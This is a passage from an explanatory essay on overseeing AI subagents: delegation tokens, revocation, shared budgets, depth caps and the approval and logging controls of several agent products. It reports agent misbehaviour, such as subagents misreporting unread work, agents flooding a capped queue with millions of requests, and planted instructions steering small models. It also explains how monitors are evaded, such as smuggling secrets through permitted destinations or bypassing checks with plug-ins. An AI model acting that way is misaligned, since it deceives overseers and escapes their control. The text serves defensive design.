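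Macaroons let the holder narrow a token without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built them from chained HMACs. An HMAC is a code computed from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. For the payment run, the server would start with a root secret that only it knows:

s₀ = HMAC(root secret, "run 123")

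s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read and write only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "queue and draft batch only")

The orchestrator receives a token containing the run's name, the restriction to reading and writing, and the code s₁. To narrow the token for a subagent, it adds a restriction to the queue and the draft batch, computes a new code, s₂, using s₁ as the key, and passes on the name, both restrictions and s₂. The subagent can't remove the added restriction because it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. When the subagent makes a request, the server recalculates the chain of codes from the root secret, compares the final code with s₂, and checks the request against every restriction.

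Anything that verifies a macaroon this way needs the root secret and could use it to forge tokens. *AIP* therefore recommends macaroons for a single organisation whose verifiers all trust one another. Related tokens called Biscuits avoid this problem by using public keys, but according to *CAPMAS* their operations are slower and the tokens are larger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, suggests building delegation tokens for agents on either design. Its example is a token that lets an agent read one project folder and do nothing else.

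A macaroon prevents its holder from widening the authority but does not require the holder to narrow it. An orchestrator can pass on its own token unchanged without breaking any rule, and all the codes will still verify. Muruaga's intersection with a role is stricter in this respect because it narrows the authority automatically.

### Withdrawing authority from a whole branch

A stop button can reach subagents only if the system records where each agent's authority came from. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) keeps this record in a table outside the models. Each entry is a grant that specifies its holder, its purpose, the labels of the data the holder may carry, the operations the holder may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further levels it may delegate. A child's grant may narrow any of these terms but not widen them, and it must allow fewer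 further levels of delegation than its parent's grant.

When somebody revokes a grant, the monitor also revokes every grant descended from it. The monitor checks an agent's whole line of ancestors before each action, because many frameworks queue work and a subagent may run after the user has cancelled the orchestrator's task. If the finance manager presses stop, the drafting subagent's next call to the payment tool fails, but payments already sent need a separate remedy.

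Macaroons allow something similar. All the narrowed copies derive from one name, "run 123", so a server that rejects the name rejects them all. To stop only one subagent, the server would need a further identifier among that subagent's restrictions. With token exchange, revocation reaches child tokens only if the authorization server tracks which token replaced which. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that revocation start automatically, so that a warning about one agent's behaviour immediately invalidates the active tokens along its delegation chain.

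### What DelegateGuard contains, and a leak it can't stop

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that whenever an agent sends data, its authority traces back to the user through an unbroken line of active grants, each within the limits of the one above. This holds because only a trusted component can create the first grant, every child grant must pass the narrowing check, and all data must pass the permission check before it moves. An agent therefore cannot send data to a destination that nobody granted, create a subagent with broader authority than its own, or act after revocation. It also cannot send the wrong kind of data through a permitted tool, provided the data is labeled correctly.

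The experiments mainly show why such a monitor is useful. Two small open models, exposed to planted instructions, proposed the action the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every proposal. Stronger models may well follow such instructions less often, but the monitor's decision doesn't depend on which model proposed the action. In a test with a more careful attacker, DelegateGuard was no better at preventing leaks than a fixed list of allowed destinations; each let through the same three of 26 attacks. It did block ten other violations that the list permitted, five by agents whose task had been cancelled and five involving data the agent had no right to send.

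In a longer test where agents conversed freely, the monitor reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked runs to nine. All nine came from a code-review task whose legitimate destination was a public comment. Each of the five tasks was attacked nine times, so the monitor never prevented the leak on this task. The overall leak rate of 20 per cent therefore equals the share of tasks with a public destination, which was one in five.

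Tran-Truong and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies to any monitor that judges a request by its holder, purpose, data labels, operation, destination and ancestry, and ignores the content and size of the message. If an active grant authorises a destination that outsiders can observe, such a monitor will permit some way of sending a secret there.

The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor allows and replaces its text with the secret. Nothing the monitor examines has changed, so it allows the new message too.

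The finance manager's equivalent is a confirmation email, which the company allows once she has approved the batch. An email with the text "we have paid invoice 114" has the same sender, purpose, operation and recipient as one that also includes a rival vendor's prices.

The proof depends on data labels staying fixed while the content changes. In the attack tests, the agents declared their own labels, so they could send a secret under a harmless one. If trusted software attached a "purchase order" label to the prices and kept it there, the monitor could refuse the second email. But the label would have to stay attached when a language model rewrote the content. One could label everything the model writes after reading a purchase order, but that would also block legitimate confirmations. Labels would not have helped with the code review, because the grant itself allowed text about a secret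 vulnerability to reach the public comment.

Some check therefore has to examine the content of messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a filter that blocked every message containing the secret. It stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending the same information to someone entitled to it. They recommend using both kinds of check, with a trusted step that decides which information may be released. That seems like sound engineering to me, but the release decision then requires the judgement that the monitor was supposed to work without.

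### Who answers for a subagent

After something has gone wrong, the manager needs to know who authorised what. Tomašev and colleagues call for permanent, unalterable records of who delegated which task to whom. Muruaga's gateway writes a log entry before each action and blocks the action if it can't write one. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so altering or deleting an old one leaves a visible break. Deleting the most recent entries leaves no break, so Muruaga advises periodically publishing the latest hash elsewhere.

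The framework of Tomašev and colleagues relies on weaker evidence when delegation crosses company boundaries. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A may have no contract with C and be unable to see its work. B then monitors C and sends A a signed report. The signature proves that B wrote the report, but B is one of the agents A is trying to oversee. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, in which case A has to trust the certifier instead.

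Liability follows the same contracts. A claims its loss from B, and B tries to recover it from C. Tomašev and colleagues fear that in a long chain, responsibility may get lost between the person who gave the task and the agent that finally acted. They propose "liability firebreaks", points agreed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or halt and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

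European law already regulates a comparable chain. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor, such as a payroll company, does the work on its behalf. Article 28 sets conditions for a processor that wants to engage another one, usually called a sub-processor:

- The controller must authorise it in writing beforehand. The authorisation can be general, but then the processor must announce any additions or replacements so that the controller can object.
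- The processor must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor by contract.
- If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller.

At a firebreak, an agent can either accept liability or halt and ask permission, while Article 28 requires both liability and permission. The difference matters most for confidential information such as the purchase orders, because an agent that accepted liability could pass them to an unknown subcontractor without asking. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, and when a task involves disclosure, only halting protects the manager.

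Article 28 has a weakness, because a contractual duty doesn't physically prevent a breach. Attenuation can partly enforce the duty by blocking a subcontractor's access to data the principal hasn't released to it. The right to object also assumes that companies change suppliers occasionally, but an orchestrator can pick one in seconds. General authorisation could still work if the principal approved a list of vendors in advance and the run stopped whenever it needed one that wasn't on the list.

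The article governs people and organisations, so a second copy of a model in the company's own harness is not a sub-processor. If the orchestrator sends personal data to another vendor's agent, however, that vendor may well be one.

An AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so nobody can usefully sue it, even if it "accepts liability." Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit a financial stake before they start work, but the money has to come from whoever operates them. A firebreak between two vendors is therefore one company's promise to another, and is worth only as much as the first company's assets or insurance. If the orchestrator and subagents all belong to the finance manager's company, that company would be insuring itself. The firebreak then shifts no liability, and only the option to halt has any effect.

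Halting to request renewed authority can also go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues warn against placing a person in a delegation chain to absorb blame without giving them meaningful control over the outcome. A manager who receives such a request without independent evidence is in that position.

In *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, Sun (2026) proposes a formula for dividing responsibility among agents. Each hand-off transfers a degree of authority between 0 and 1. If an orchestrator passes 0.8 to a subagent, which passes half of that to its own subagent, the two subagents each get a share of 0.4. Sun claims that the shares always sum to one, but here they sum to 0.8. The formula gives no share to the orchestrator, and assigning it the missing 0.2 would repair the sum. Sun has not yet published experiments, and it is unclear how anyone would measure the degrees of authority. The shares might help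 an engineer decide which agent to fix first, but an unpaid vendor could not use them to determine whom to sue.

### Reach and the quality of work

The theorems in this field cover which resources an agent can access, where it can send data, and whether its authority is still active. They hold if every action passes through the monitor and the first grant is correct. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient external destination to the first grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor worked as designed. A plug-in with its own network connection would bypass the monitor.

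An agent can still do poor or dishonest work within the limits of its authority. Of the 510 InjecAgent attacks that aim at direct harm, 60.4 per cent got past Muruaga's complete list of forbidden pairs, because each needed only a single permitted action. In the AgentDojo tests, most of the surviving attacks created or changed the same type of item as the user's own task did, such as a calendar event.

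In the payment run, the anomaly subagent can report on bills it never opened without exceeding its permissions. The drafting subagent can copy a wrong bank account number into the batch, since writing the batch is its job. If the manager approves that batch, the approval token will ensure that the bank receives it as approved, including the wrong number.

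## Budgets shared by a parent agent and its subagents

Permissions rarely limit how often an agent may use them. An agent with permission to search the web could search once or a hundred thousand times without exceeding its authority. A budget adds a limit. For the payment run, the company could cap tokens, money, time, the number of agents, the depth of delegation, or the number of irreversible actions.

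The unit of a shared budget determines what it limits. A million tokens cost more on a large model than on a small one, so a token ceiling doesn't determine the bill. A thirty-minute limit stops a stuck agent, but twenty agents working in parallel can do ten hours of work in that time.

Muruaga combines several units in a delegation budget with six ceilings:

- delegation depth
- cumulative blast radius, which adds up scores between 0 and 1 that the company gives each resource for the damage an agent could do there
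- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity class of the data
- cross-domain composition, meaning combinations of actions from separate areas, such as accounts and email
- compute cost

The infrastructure tracks all six limits from the start of the session, and the agents cannot negotiate them. The run uses up its allowances for blast radius, irreversible effects and compute cost as it proceeds. Depth and sensitivity class are fixed limits that don't run down, so an agent that may handle internal documents, for example, may handle any number of them.

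### Dividing a budget among subagents

When a parent agent shares out anything that gets used up, such as tokens, the subagents' shares must add up to no more than the parent has left. The rule of attenuation, that no subagent may have more than its parent, doesn't ensure this. An orchestrator with 400,000 tokens could follow the rule and give each of four subagents a ceiling of 400,000, and together they could use 1.6 million. By contrast, if the orchestrator gives all four its permission to read the payment queue, the run as a whole can read no more than before.

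Under Muruaga's rule, budget ceilings can only go down from parent to subagent, and each subagent starts with its parent's consumption counted against it. In his test with a budget of two transfers, the system blocked the third. But the rule covers only a single chain of agents. If an orchestrator that has made no transfers starts two subagents with the same budget of two, each inherits a count of zero, and together they can make four transfers unless they share a counter.

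With a common pool, all four subagents draw on the same 400,000 tokens. No tokens sit unused in a separate allowance, but one subagent caught in a loop can use up everything before the drafting subagent has started. Fixed shares of 100,000 prevent that but can leave tokens unused where they are needed elsewhere: the purchase-order subagent may run out at the twentieth bill while the receiving-records subagent finishes with 70,000 left. The orchestrator could instead assign the shares, since it knows which part of the task is largest, and hold back a reserve for whichever subagent runs short. The company then relies on the orchestrator's judgement to divide the tokens, but the harness can still enforce the total by rejecting any assignment larger than what remains.

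### Limits on depth and on the number of agents

A depth limit by itself does very little to restrict the number of agents. If each agent starts ten subagents, a tree with five levels of subagents has 111,111 agents, including the orchestrator. With two subagents each, the total at the same depth is 63. If each agent starts b subagents (b > 1) and the depth is d, the total is (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1).

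Makers of coding agents have changed their limits on subagents several times in 2026. When Anthropic (2026) first let Claude Code's subagents start other subagents, in June, it capped the chains at five levels. In July, it turned this nesting off by default and capped the number of subagents running at once at 20, so that a single message could no longer start an unlimited number of them. Anthropic's current documentation, *Create custom subagents*, lists a default of three levels and the same cap of 20. If each agent above the lowest level started ten subagents, three levels would still allow 1,111 agents over a run, including the main agent.

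The cap of 20 applies to agents running at the same time, and Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. If all 20 places stay full and each subagent takes two minutes, a session can run 4,800 subagents in eight hours. Claude Code doesn't enforce the cap in sessions that use the ultracode setting. It also doesn't check the cap when the orchestrator resumes a finished subagent, although the resumed subagent counts toward it. A developer can limit the number of turns a subagent takes. A subagent that reaches this limit has to report back, but the orchestrator may then resume it.

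OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had tighter defaults in May 2026. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists default limits of one level of depth and six open agent threads, and warns that a higher depth limit can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation. These defaults still allow a large run. Codex has an experimental function that starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet, with a default time limit of 1,800 seconds per worker. Processing a thousand rows, six at a time, could therefore take 83 hours and use 500 hours of agent time without exceeding any of the three limits.

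At that time Codex started subagents only when a user asked for them. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later mode in which Codex may start them whenever it judges delegation useful. The caps on threads and depth still apply, and they matter more in this mode because the user may not know that Codex has started any subagents.

It also matters whether a cap applies to the whole run or to each agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, allows each agent five active children by default, and agents further down get their own allowance instead of sharing the first agent's. A run can therefore have 30 active subagents with two levels of delegation and 155 with three, far more than the cap of five suggests.

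Apart from cost, a reason to limit the number of agents is that much of a large group's work may go unused. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a computer game together. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few of these made it into the game. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, though some did so mainly by keeping to their own files. A sensible limit therefore depends on the model and on how much the parts of the task overlap, and a company should test its limit again when it changes models.

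### Counting what a whole run spends

Companies commonly limit spending by month or by API key, the secret code that identifies a program to a model provider. Microsoft, which built the TokenOps system to control the cost of individual runs, explains why such limits miss a run that spends too much. A monthly cap may take effect only after the run has finished. A gateway that checks requests one by one doesn't detect that a few hundred ordinary calls belong to the same run, especially if the agents use several keys or providers.

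TokenOps gives every run an identifier, which the agents' software carries along at each hand-off. A small program around each agent's model and tools then does the accounting:

1. Before a call, it looks up what the run has spent so far.
2. It allows the call, makes it smaller, sends it to a cheaper model or refuses it.
3. After the call, it records the actual cost in a shared ledger under the run, the agent and the step.

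The cost of a run is the sum, over all its calls, of input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price. Because the ledger records each call separately, the company can see, for example, that the anomaly subagent used 60 per cent of the money, and on which bills. It can do so only for calls that pass through this program. If a subagent's software drops the identifier, or the subagent reaches a model some other way, the run's budget does not include that spending.

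In Microsoft's first version, a research agent and a summarising agent ran as separate processes that shared a run identifier and a budget of $2. Each process kept its own count, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count into one ledger that both agents used.

A shared ledger can still fail when several agents use it at the same moment, because even an accurate balance doesn't include what the other agents are about to spend. Suppose 50,000 tokens remain in the pool. Eight subagents check the balance at once, see that tokens are left, and each make a call that uses 60,000. Together they spend 480,000, which overdraws the pool by 430,000.

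The remedy is to reserve the most a call could cost before making it. The ledger admits a call only if

spent + reserved + maximum cost of this call ≤ budget

and it must make the comparison and record the reservation in one indivisible step, so that no other agent can slip in between. In the example, the first subagent asks for 60,000 tokens, the ledger finds only 50,000, and the call doesn't go ahead unless the subagent asks for a shorter output. If the maximum were 20,000, the ledger would admit two calls and refuse the other six until one of the two had finished. When a call uses less than its maximum, the rest goes back into the pool. Reservation therefore slows a run down when agents ask for far more than they use, and it requires that every call have a known maximum. A model's output has one, because the caller can set it, but a paid outside service may not.

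TokenOps includes a check of this kind, which shortens or refuses a call whose worst case would exceed the budget. By default, the check reads a local copy of the shared ledger and updates the ledger just after the call. This is probably good enough for agents that take turns, as Microsoft's two did, but eight parallel subagents could all read the same outdated copy. A strict setting reads the shared ledger itself before every call, which is slower because each read goes over the network.

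Microsoft tested TokenOps on runs designed to go wrong, for instance by giving a research agent garbled search results so that it kept searching. At about 80 per cent of the budget, TokenOps switched to a cheaper model and told the agent to answer from what it had, and at 100 per cent it halted the run. Over 27 trials, the average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The test compared TokenOps only with having no control, so it doesn't show whether TokenOps does better than a simple limit on steps. A run can also finish within the cap and still give a wrong answer, and an agent told to stop searching may well give a worse one. Microsoft acknowledges that the system can't determine whether the money was well spent.

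### How agents behave when resources run short

A subagent that has nearly used up its budget may have a good reason to need more. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets the subagent ask for it. The orchestrator gives each subagent a goal, some background, a set of tools and a budget counted in steps. The subagent can pause at any point and send a message that describes its progress, the change it wants and the tool results that support the request. The orchestrator then either changes the terms and lets the subagent continue from where it paused, or stops it.

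In AOrchestra, an earlier system by Ruan and colleagues, the orchestrator has to wait until a subagent finishes or runs out of steps. It can then start another with better terms, but the new subagent lacks the old one's working memory. Feng and colleagues give a simple upper bound on the chance that help arrives in time when the orchestrator has to wait. If a subagent has to work for at least H steps at a stretch, trouble is equally likely to start at any of them, and help is useful only within δ steps of that point, the chance is at most δ/H. With H = 50 and δ = 5, it is at most one in ten.

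Feng and colleagues compared their system with others on research, digital-assistant and software engineering tasks. Its success rate was on average 9.1 per cent higher than that of the strongest alternative in relative terms, so a rate of 50 per cent would rise to about 54.6 per cent. They also used the subagents' requests to train small models as orchestrators, which raised these models' success by 10 per cent over other training methods.

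These gains are averaged over all the changes a subagent could request, including a clearer goal or a missing tool, so they don't show how much a larger budget contributed. They also give little evidence of whether subagents ask for more than they need. The subagent picks the evidence for its own request, and another agent decides whether to grant it. If the orchestrator can grant extra steps only from the run's remaining budget, a poor decision leaves less for the other subagents but doesn't raise total spending above what the principal agreed to.

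When nobody allocates a scarce resource, the outcome can be much worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, Anthropic counted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic attributes this to the tendency of copies of one model to act alike in the same situation, which led all the agents to adopt a tactic that might otherwise have been one agent's bad habit.

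This experiment used peer agents and a single run, so its results don't show how often an orchestrator's subagents would do the same. An orchestrator could have given each agent a turn. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on rules, but adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate. A request limit built into the queue wouldn't depend on either.

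A token budget would probably have done little here, because the background programs were ordinary software. An agent uses a few thousand tokens to write such a program, which can then make millions of requests without calling a model again or using more tokens. A company therefore needs separate limits on the resources its agents use through their tools.

### What checking costs the orchestrator

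Supervising subagents also uses part of the budget. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay on software developer Martin Fowler's website, Garg (2026) describes a Claude Code session with four subagents working on one program. While subagents were still running, the orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. He expected a short status report, but the tool copied a subagent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context window. A second check did the same.

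Garg later asked the orchestrator to assess its own delegation. It concluded that these checks had cost more than all the work the four subagents had duplicated. Garg doesn't accept this as a measurement, because he had no record of the cost of each call and the orchestrator was judging its own mistake. A ledger like Microsoft's would have shown whether the orchestrator was right.

For Garg, the tokens were a one-time expense and the lasting damage was the clutter, which makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters. But the expense recurs as well. A model receives its whole context as input on every call, so a transcript of 40,000 tokens that stays there for 50 more calls adds two million input tokens to the run. (Providers often charge less for input they have recently processed, which reduces the cost without removing it.)

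He responded by giving the orchestrator standing instructions to prefer two to four subagents at a time, consider merging tasks before starting five or more, and never fetch a full transcript to answer a simple question. He also considered approving every new subagent himself, but decided against it because he expected he would soon approve them automatically.

These rules probably improve the orchestrator's work, but they make it a weaker supervisor because they give it a reason not to look closely at what its subagents did. That is a good argument for having a separate program or a person read the subagents' full transcripts, which adds no tokens to the orchestrator's context.

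### A cheap action that does great harm

Limits on tokens, money, time and agents control how large a run becomes. But an email that leaks the purchase orders may use only a few hundred tokens, so a budget small enough to prevent it would also prevent the rest of the work.

The ceiling on irreversible effects is meant for this case. The company could set it to zero for the payment run until the manager approves the batch. The drafting subagent's first call to the payment tool would then fail, regardless of its task description. But a ceiling of zero is a ban, and a company that never needs payments from a run could withhold the tool instead.

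After approval, the ceiling has to rise to 31 payments, but 31 payments to the wrong accounts would also stay within it. The company can add a limit on the total amount or on each payment, which would cap the possible loss but not ensure that the payments are correct.

Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. Muruaga treats this as a matter of degree. His system scores each action from 0 to 1 for irreversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity, and requires approval if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6, the scores might look like this:

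| Action | Irreversibility | Blast radius | Sensitivity | Weighted sum | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate payment | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Payment held for a day | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | No |
| Purchase orders sent to an outsider | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Small correction in the ledger | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | No |

The second row shows how much depends on the person who assigns the scores, since a one-day hold makes a payment reversible only if somebody looks at it during that day. In the last row, a single correction needs no approval, so five hundred corrections judged separately would need none either. Muruaga therefore uses both the approval rule, which catches a single serious action, and a cumulative ceiling, which catches the five hundred corrections.

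A ceiling on the number of irreversible actions limits the total loss to that number times the largest loss one action can cause. A company can keep the total small for payments by capping each amount, but it can't do the same for emails that might leak confidential prices, because the first email may contain all of them.

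## What shipped products let the principal see and stop

A principal can use only the controls her product has, and agent products have quite different ones. Anthropic's Claude Code comes with ready-made subagents, and the company's Agent SDK lets developers build other applications on the same harness. Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* documents Hermes, an agent that people run from a terminal, a desktop program or a chat service. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* covers a toolkit for developers who code their own agents. In ClickHouse's agent builder, users put agents together from a settings menu.

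The table shows what the makers' documentation tells a buyer. Where an entry reads "not stated", the product may still have the feature.

| | Claude Code | Hermes | Cloudflare Agents | ClickHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Anthropic, undated, covers versions up to 2.1.314 | Nous Research, undated, online in October 2026 | Cloudflare, July 2026 | ClickHouse, undated beta, online in May 2026 |
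| Default permissions | The parent's tools and permission mode, minus a few tools | The parent's tools and credentials, minus a few tools | Depend on the code the developer writes | The child's own tools |
| Can someone narrow them? | Yes, most reliably with a list of tools | By default, only by narrowing the parent's | In the child's code | Yes, by attaching fewer tools |
| Can someone widen them? | Yes, in the subagent's definition | Not the model; an add-on can | In the child's code | Yes, by attaching more tools |
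| Who answers approval requests? | The user, or a second model in auto mode | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| What does the parent see? | The final report | The final summary, and a live log if it opens one | Whatever the child's code returns or streams | The final answer |
| Where is the full trace, and who can read it? | In the user's files, for 30 days by default | In a log that the user and the parent can read, for 7 days | Not stated; each child has its own database | Not stated |
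| Does stopping a parent stop its children? | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated |

### What a subagent inherits

A Claude Code subagent starts with the main conversation's tools, except for a few such as the one for asking the user questions. A developer can shorten the list, and any tool left off it is absent from the subagent's session.

Permission modes, which determine which actions need approval, are a less dependable way to restrict a subagent. Manual mode requires approval for most changes, plan mode allows only reading, and bypass mode skips nearly all approval requests. A developer can give a subagent its own mode, but the main conversation's mode may override it. If the main conversation runs in bypass mode, so does every subagent, even a reviewer that its developer set to plan mode. If the main conversation runs in manual mode, a subagent can use a looser mode that allows file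 edits without approval, but not bypass mode.

A developer can also connect a subagent to outside services that the main conversation can't use. Anthropic suggests this as a way to keep tool descriptions out of the main context window. A subagent may therefore still have the bank connection after it is taken away from the orchestrator. The same is true in ClickHouse, where each child has its own tools.

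Hermes comes closest to attenuation. A child inherits its parent's tools, and the model cannot request others when it delegates. By default it cannot request fewer either, so the purchase-order subagent would get the same writing tools as the orchestrator. An official add-on lets a child run under another user profile, with that profile's credentials. Nous Research warns users to list only profiles whose keys they are happy for the agent to use.

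### Who approves a subagent's actions

In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a subagent's approval requests and identifies which subagent made them. The user can refuse one action and let the subagent carry on. The orchestrator can't answer for her, because no message from an agent counts as approval. But if she allows something for the rest of the session, the permission applies throughout the session, including in the main conversation. A finance manager who gets tired of approving the drafting subagent's edits could therefore give the same permission to agents she wasn't thinking about. According to Anthropic, some requests in applications built on the Agent SDK go to a function that the developer supplies, so a program may answer them.

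An approval request protects the principal only if she reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one request for a plainly dangerous command partway through their work on code. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding them as a second check would have helped very little. However, they weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be at work.

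Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that auto mode has since become the default for terminal and VS Code sessions. Unless a Claude Code user or her company chooses otherwise, a model now gives most of the approvals in these sessions.

### Automatic checks at a hand-off

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this second model, called a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose so that the agent's arguments can't influence the decision, and it removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

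Delegation creates a gap in this design, because inside a subagent the orchestrator's task description takes the place of the user's message. If the manager asked only for a draft but the orchestrator tells the drafting subagent to "issue the payments", a classifier that watches only that subagent will treat the payments as the user's request. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the moment of delegation, when the classifier still has access to the manager's original message and can block the delegation.

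The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes. It reviews the subagent's whole sequence of actions, since a file or web page may have redirected the subagent midway. If it finds a problem, it adds a security warning to the report but still delivers the report to the orchestrator. By then the subagent has already acted, and the manager may not learn of the warning unless the orchestrator tells her. This check protects the orchestrator from a compromised subagent, but it doesn't give the principal information that the overseen agents don't influence.

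The user hears about repeated blocks because Claude Code goes back to asking her for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

Anthropic has published several figures for how often the classifier misses a dangerous action. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test in which the miss rate was much higher.

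| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases of Claude going beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Generated attempts at data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements to the classifier | Not published | 7% | Anthropic |
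| Stress test of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 142 | 81% | besthub.dev |

The first row is the most relevant to a cooperative but careless subagent, but it covers only 52 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified something the user had said as consent. For example, it counted "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

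The stress test's figures imply that the classifier never reviewed 51 of the 115 actions counted as misses. These were most likely edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check because users can review them later. The classifier missed 70 per cent of the actions that it reviewed and should have blocked. It also blocked 19.8 per cent of harmless actions, compared with 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls at Anthropic. The rates depend on which actions the testers choose, so a company can't assume that any of them applies to its own runs. None of them measures the two checks at the hand-off.

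Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against instructions planted in web pages and tool results. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average with all safeguards off, so auto mode had almost no room to improve the result. Automatic review made a larger difference in OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, where it lowered the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that review, and that the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools.

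### From separate records to a trace tree

A run with five agents produces five traces. To put them together, each record needs an identifier for the run, one for the agent, and one for the agent that started it. Suppose that in the payment run the drafting subagent starts a helper to fill in the bank details:

| Agent | Run | Started by | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, orchestrator | 123 | the manager | reads the payment queue |
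| B, purchase orders | 123 | A | reads 31 purchase orders |
| E, drafting | 123 | A | writes the batch |
| F, helper | 123 | E | issues two payments |

An auditor collects every record for run 123 and arranges the agents in a tree. The top agent is the one the manager started, and each of the others goes under the agent that started it. When she finds the two payments in F's trace, she can follow the links up to E and A and read the task description at each hand-off to see whether the ban on payments disappeared between A and E or between E and F.

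If F's record doesn't name its parent, she still knows that the payments belong to run 123 but not whose instruction led to them. If the record lacks the run identifier, a search for run 123 won't find F, and a stop command that relies on these records may not reach F.

Anthropic's Agent SDK labels a subagent's messages with an identifier for the tool call that contains the task description, which is more useful than the parent's name alone. Cloudflare gives each child a list of all its ancestors, starting from the top. F would carry the names of A and E, so the auditor could still trace it to A if E's record were missing.

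Some work falls outside the tree of agents. A Cloudflare subagent can start a workflow, which is a job with its own controls, and record it only in the subagent's own database. Cloudflare notes that the parent doesn't automatically list or control such workflows, so the developer has to write the code that connects them.

### Watching a run and keeping the record

Claude Code and Hermes let the user see more than the orchestrator normally sees. Claude Code shows running subagents as a tree and lets the user open any of their transcripts. Hermes logs each subagent's tool calls and results with timestamps as it works, and its terminal interface adds up the cost and the files touched for each branch.

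Hermes also reports some facts without relying on what the subagent writes. A subagent may finish by claiming that a program it started is still running. When the subagent ends, Hermes shuts down any such programs that the subagent hasn't formally passed to its parent, and reports to the parent which ones it shut down. If each subagent works in its own copy of a project, Hermes can report whether that copy contains unsaved changes. If it fails to inspect the copy, it marks the result as unchecked instead of reporting that nothing changed.

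Both products have weak log retention. Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default, and Hermes clears logs older than seven days whenever it starts new subagents. An internal auditor who arrives a month after the payment run would find nothing in Hermes, and perhaps nothing in Claude Code unless the company had extended the retention period. The files are also stored on the machine where the agents work, so an agent with enough access could alter them. A company that wants reliable evidence should copy each tool call to a separate system as it happens.

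In Cloudflare's toolkit, stopping a subagent preserves its database, but deleting the subagent erases its database and those of its own subagents. A subagent's code can request the subagent's deletion. If the developer keeps traces in the subagent's database, the cleanup at the end of a task can destroy them.

### Stopping a branch

The stop command in Hermes passes down the tree, ending the session's subagents and the workers they are waiting for. Each one returns whatever it had finished, marked as interrupted. A user can also stop one subagent and leave its siblings running.

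Stopping a subagent doesn't always take effect at once. When a parent agent in Hermes stops a subagent, the subagent ends only at the next break between steps, so a payment call already under way could still go through. A correction can also arrive too late. Hermes then notifies the parent that the subagent finished before receiving it, which at least prevents the parent from treating the correction as followed.

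If Hermes crashes while a subagent is working, it records the outcome as "unknown", because it can't determine what the subagent did outside the program. The finance manager would then have reason to check the bank before running the task again, since an automatic restart could pay the same bills twice.

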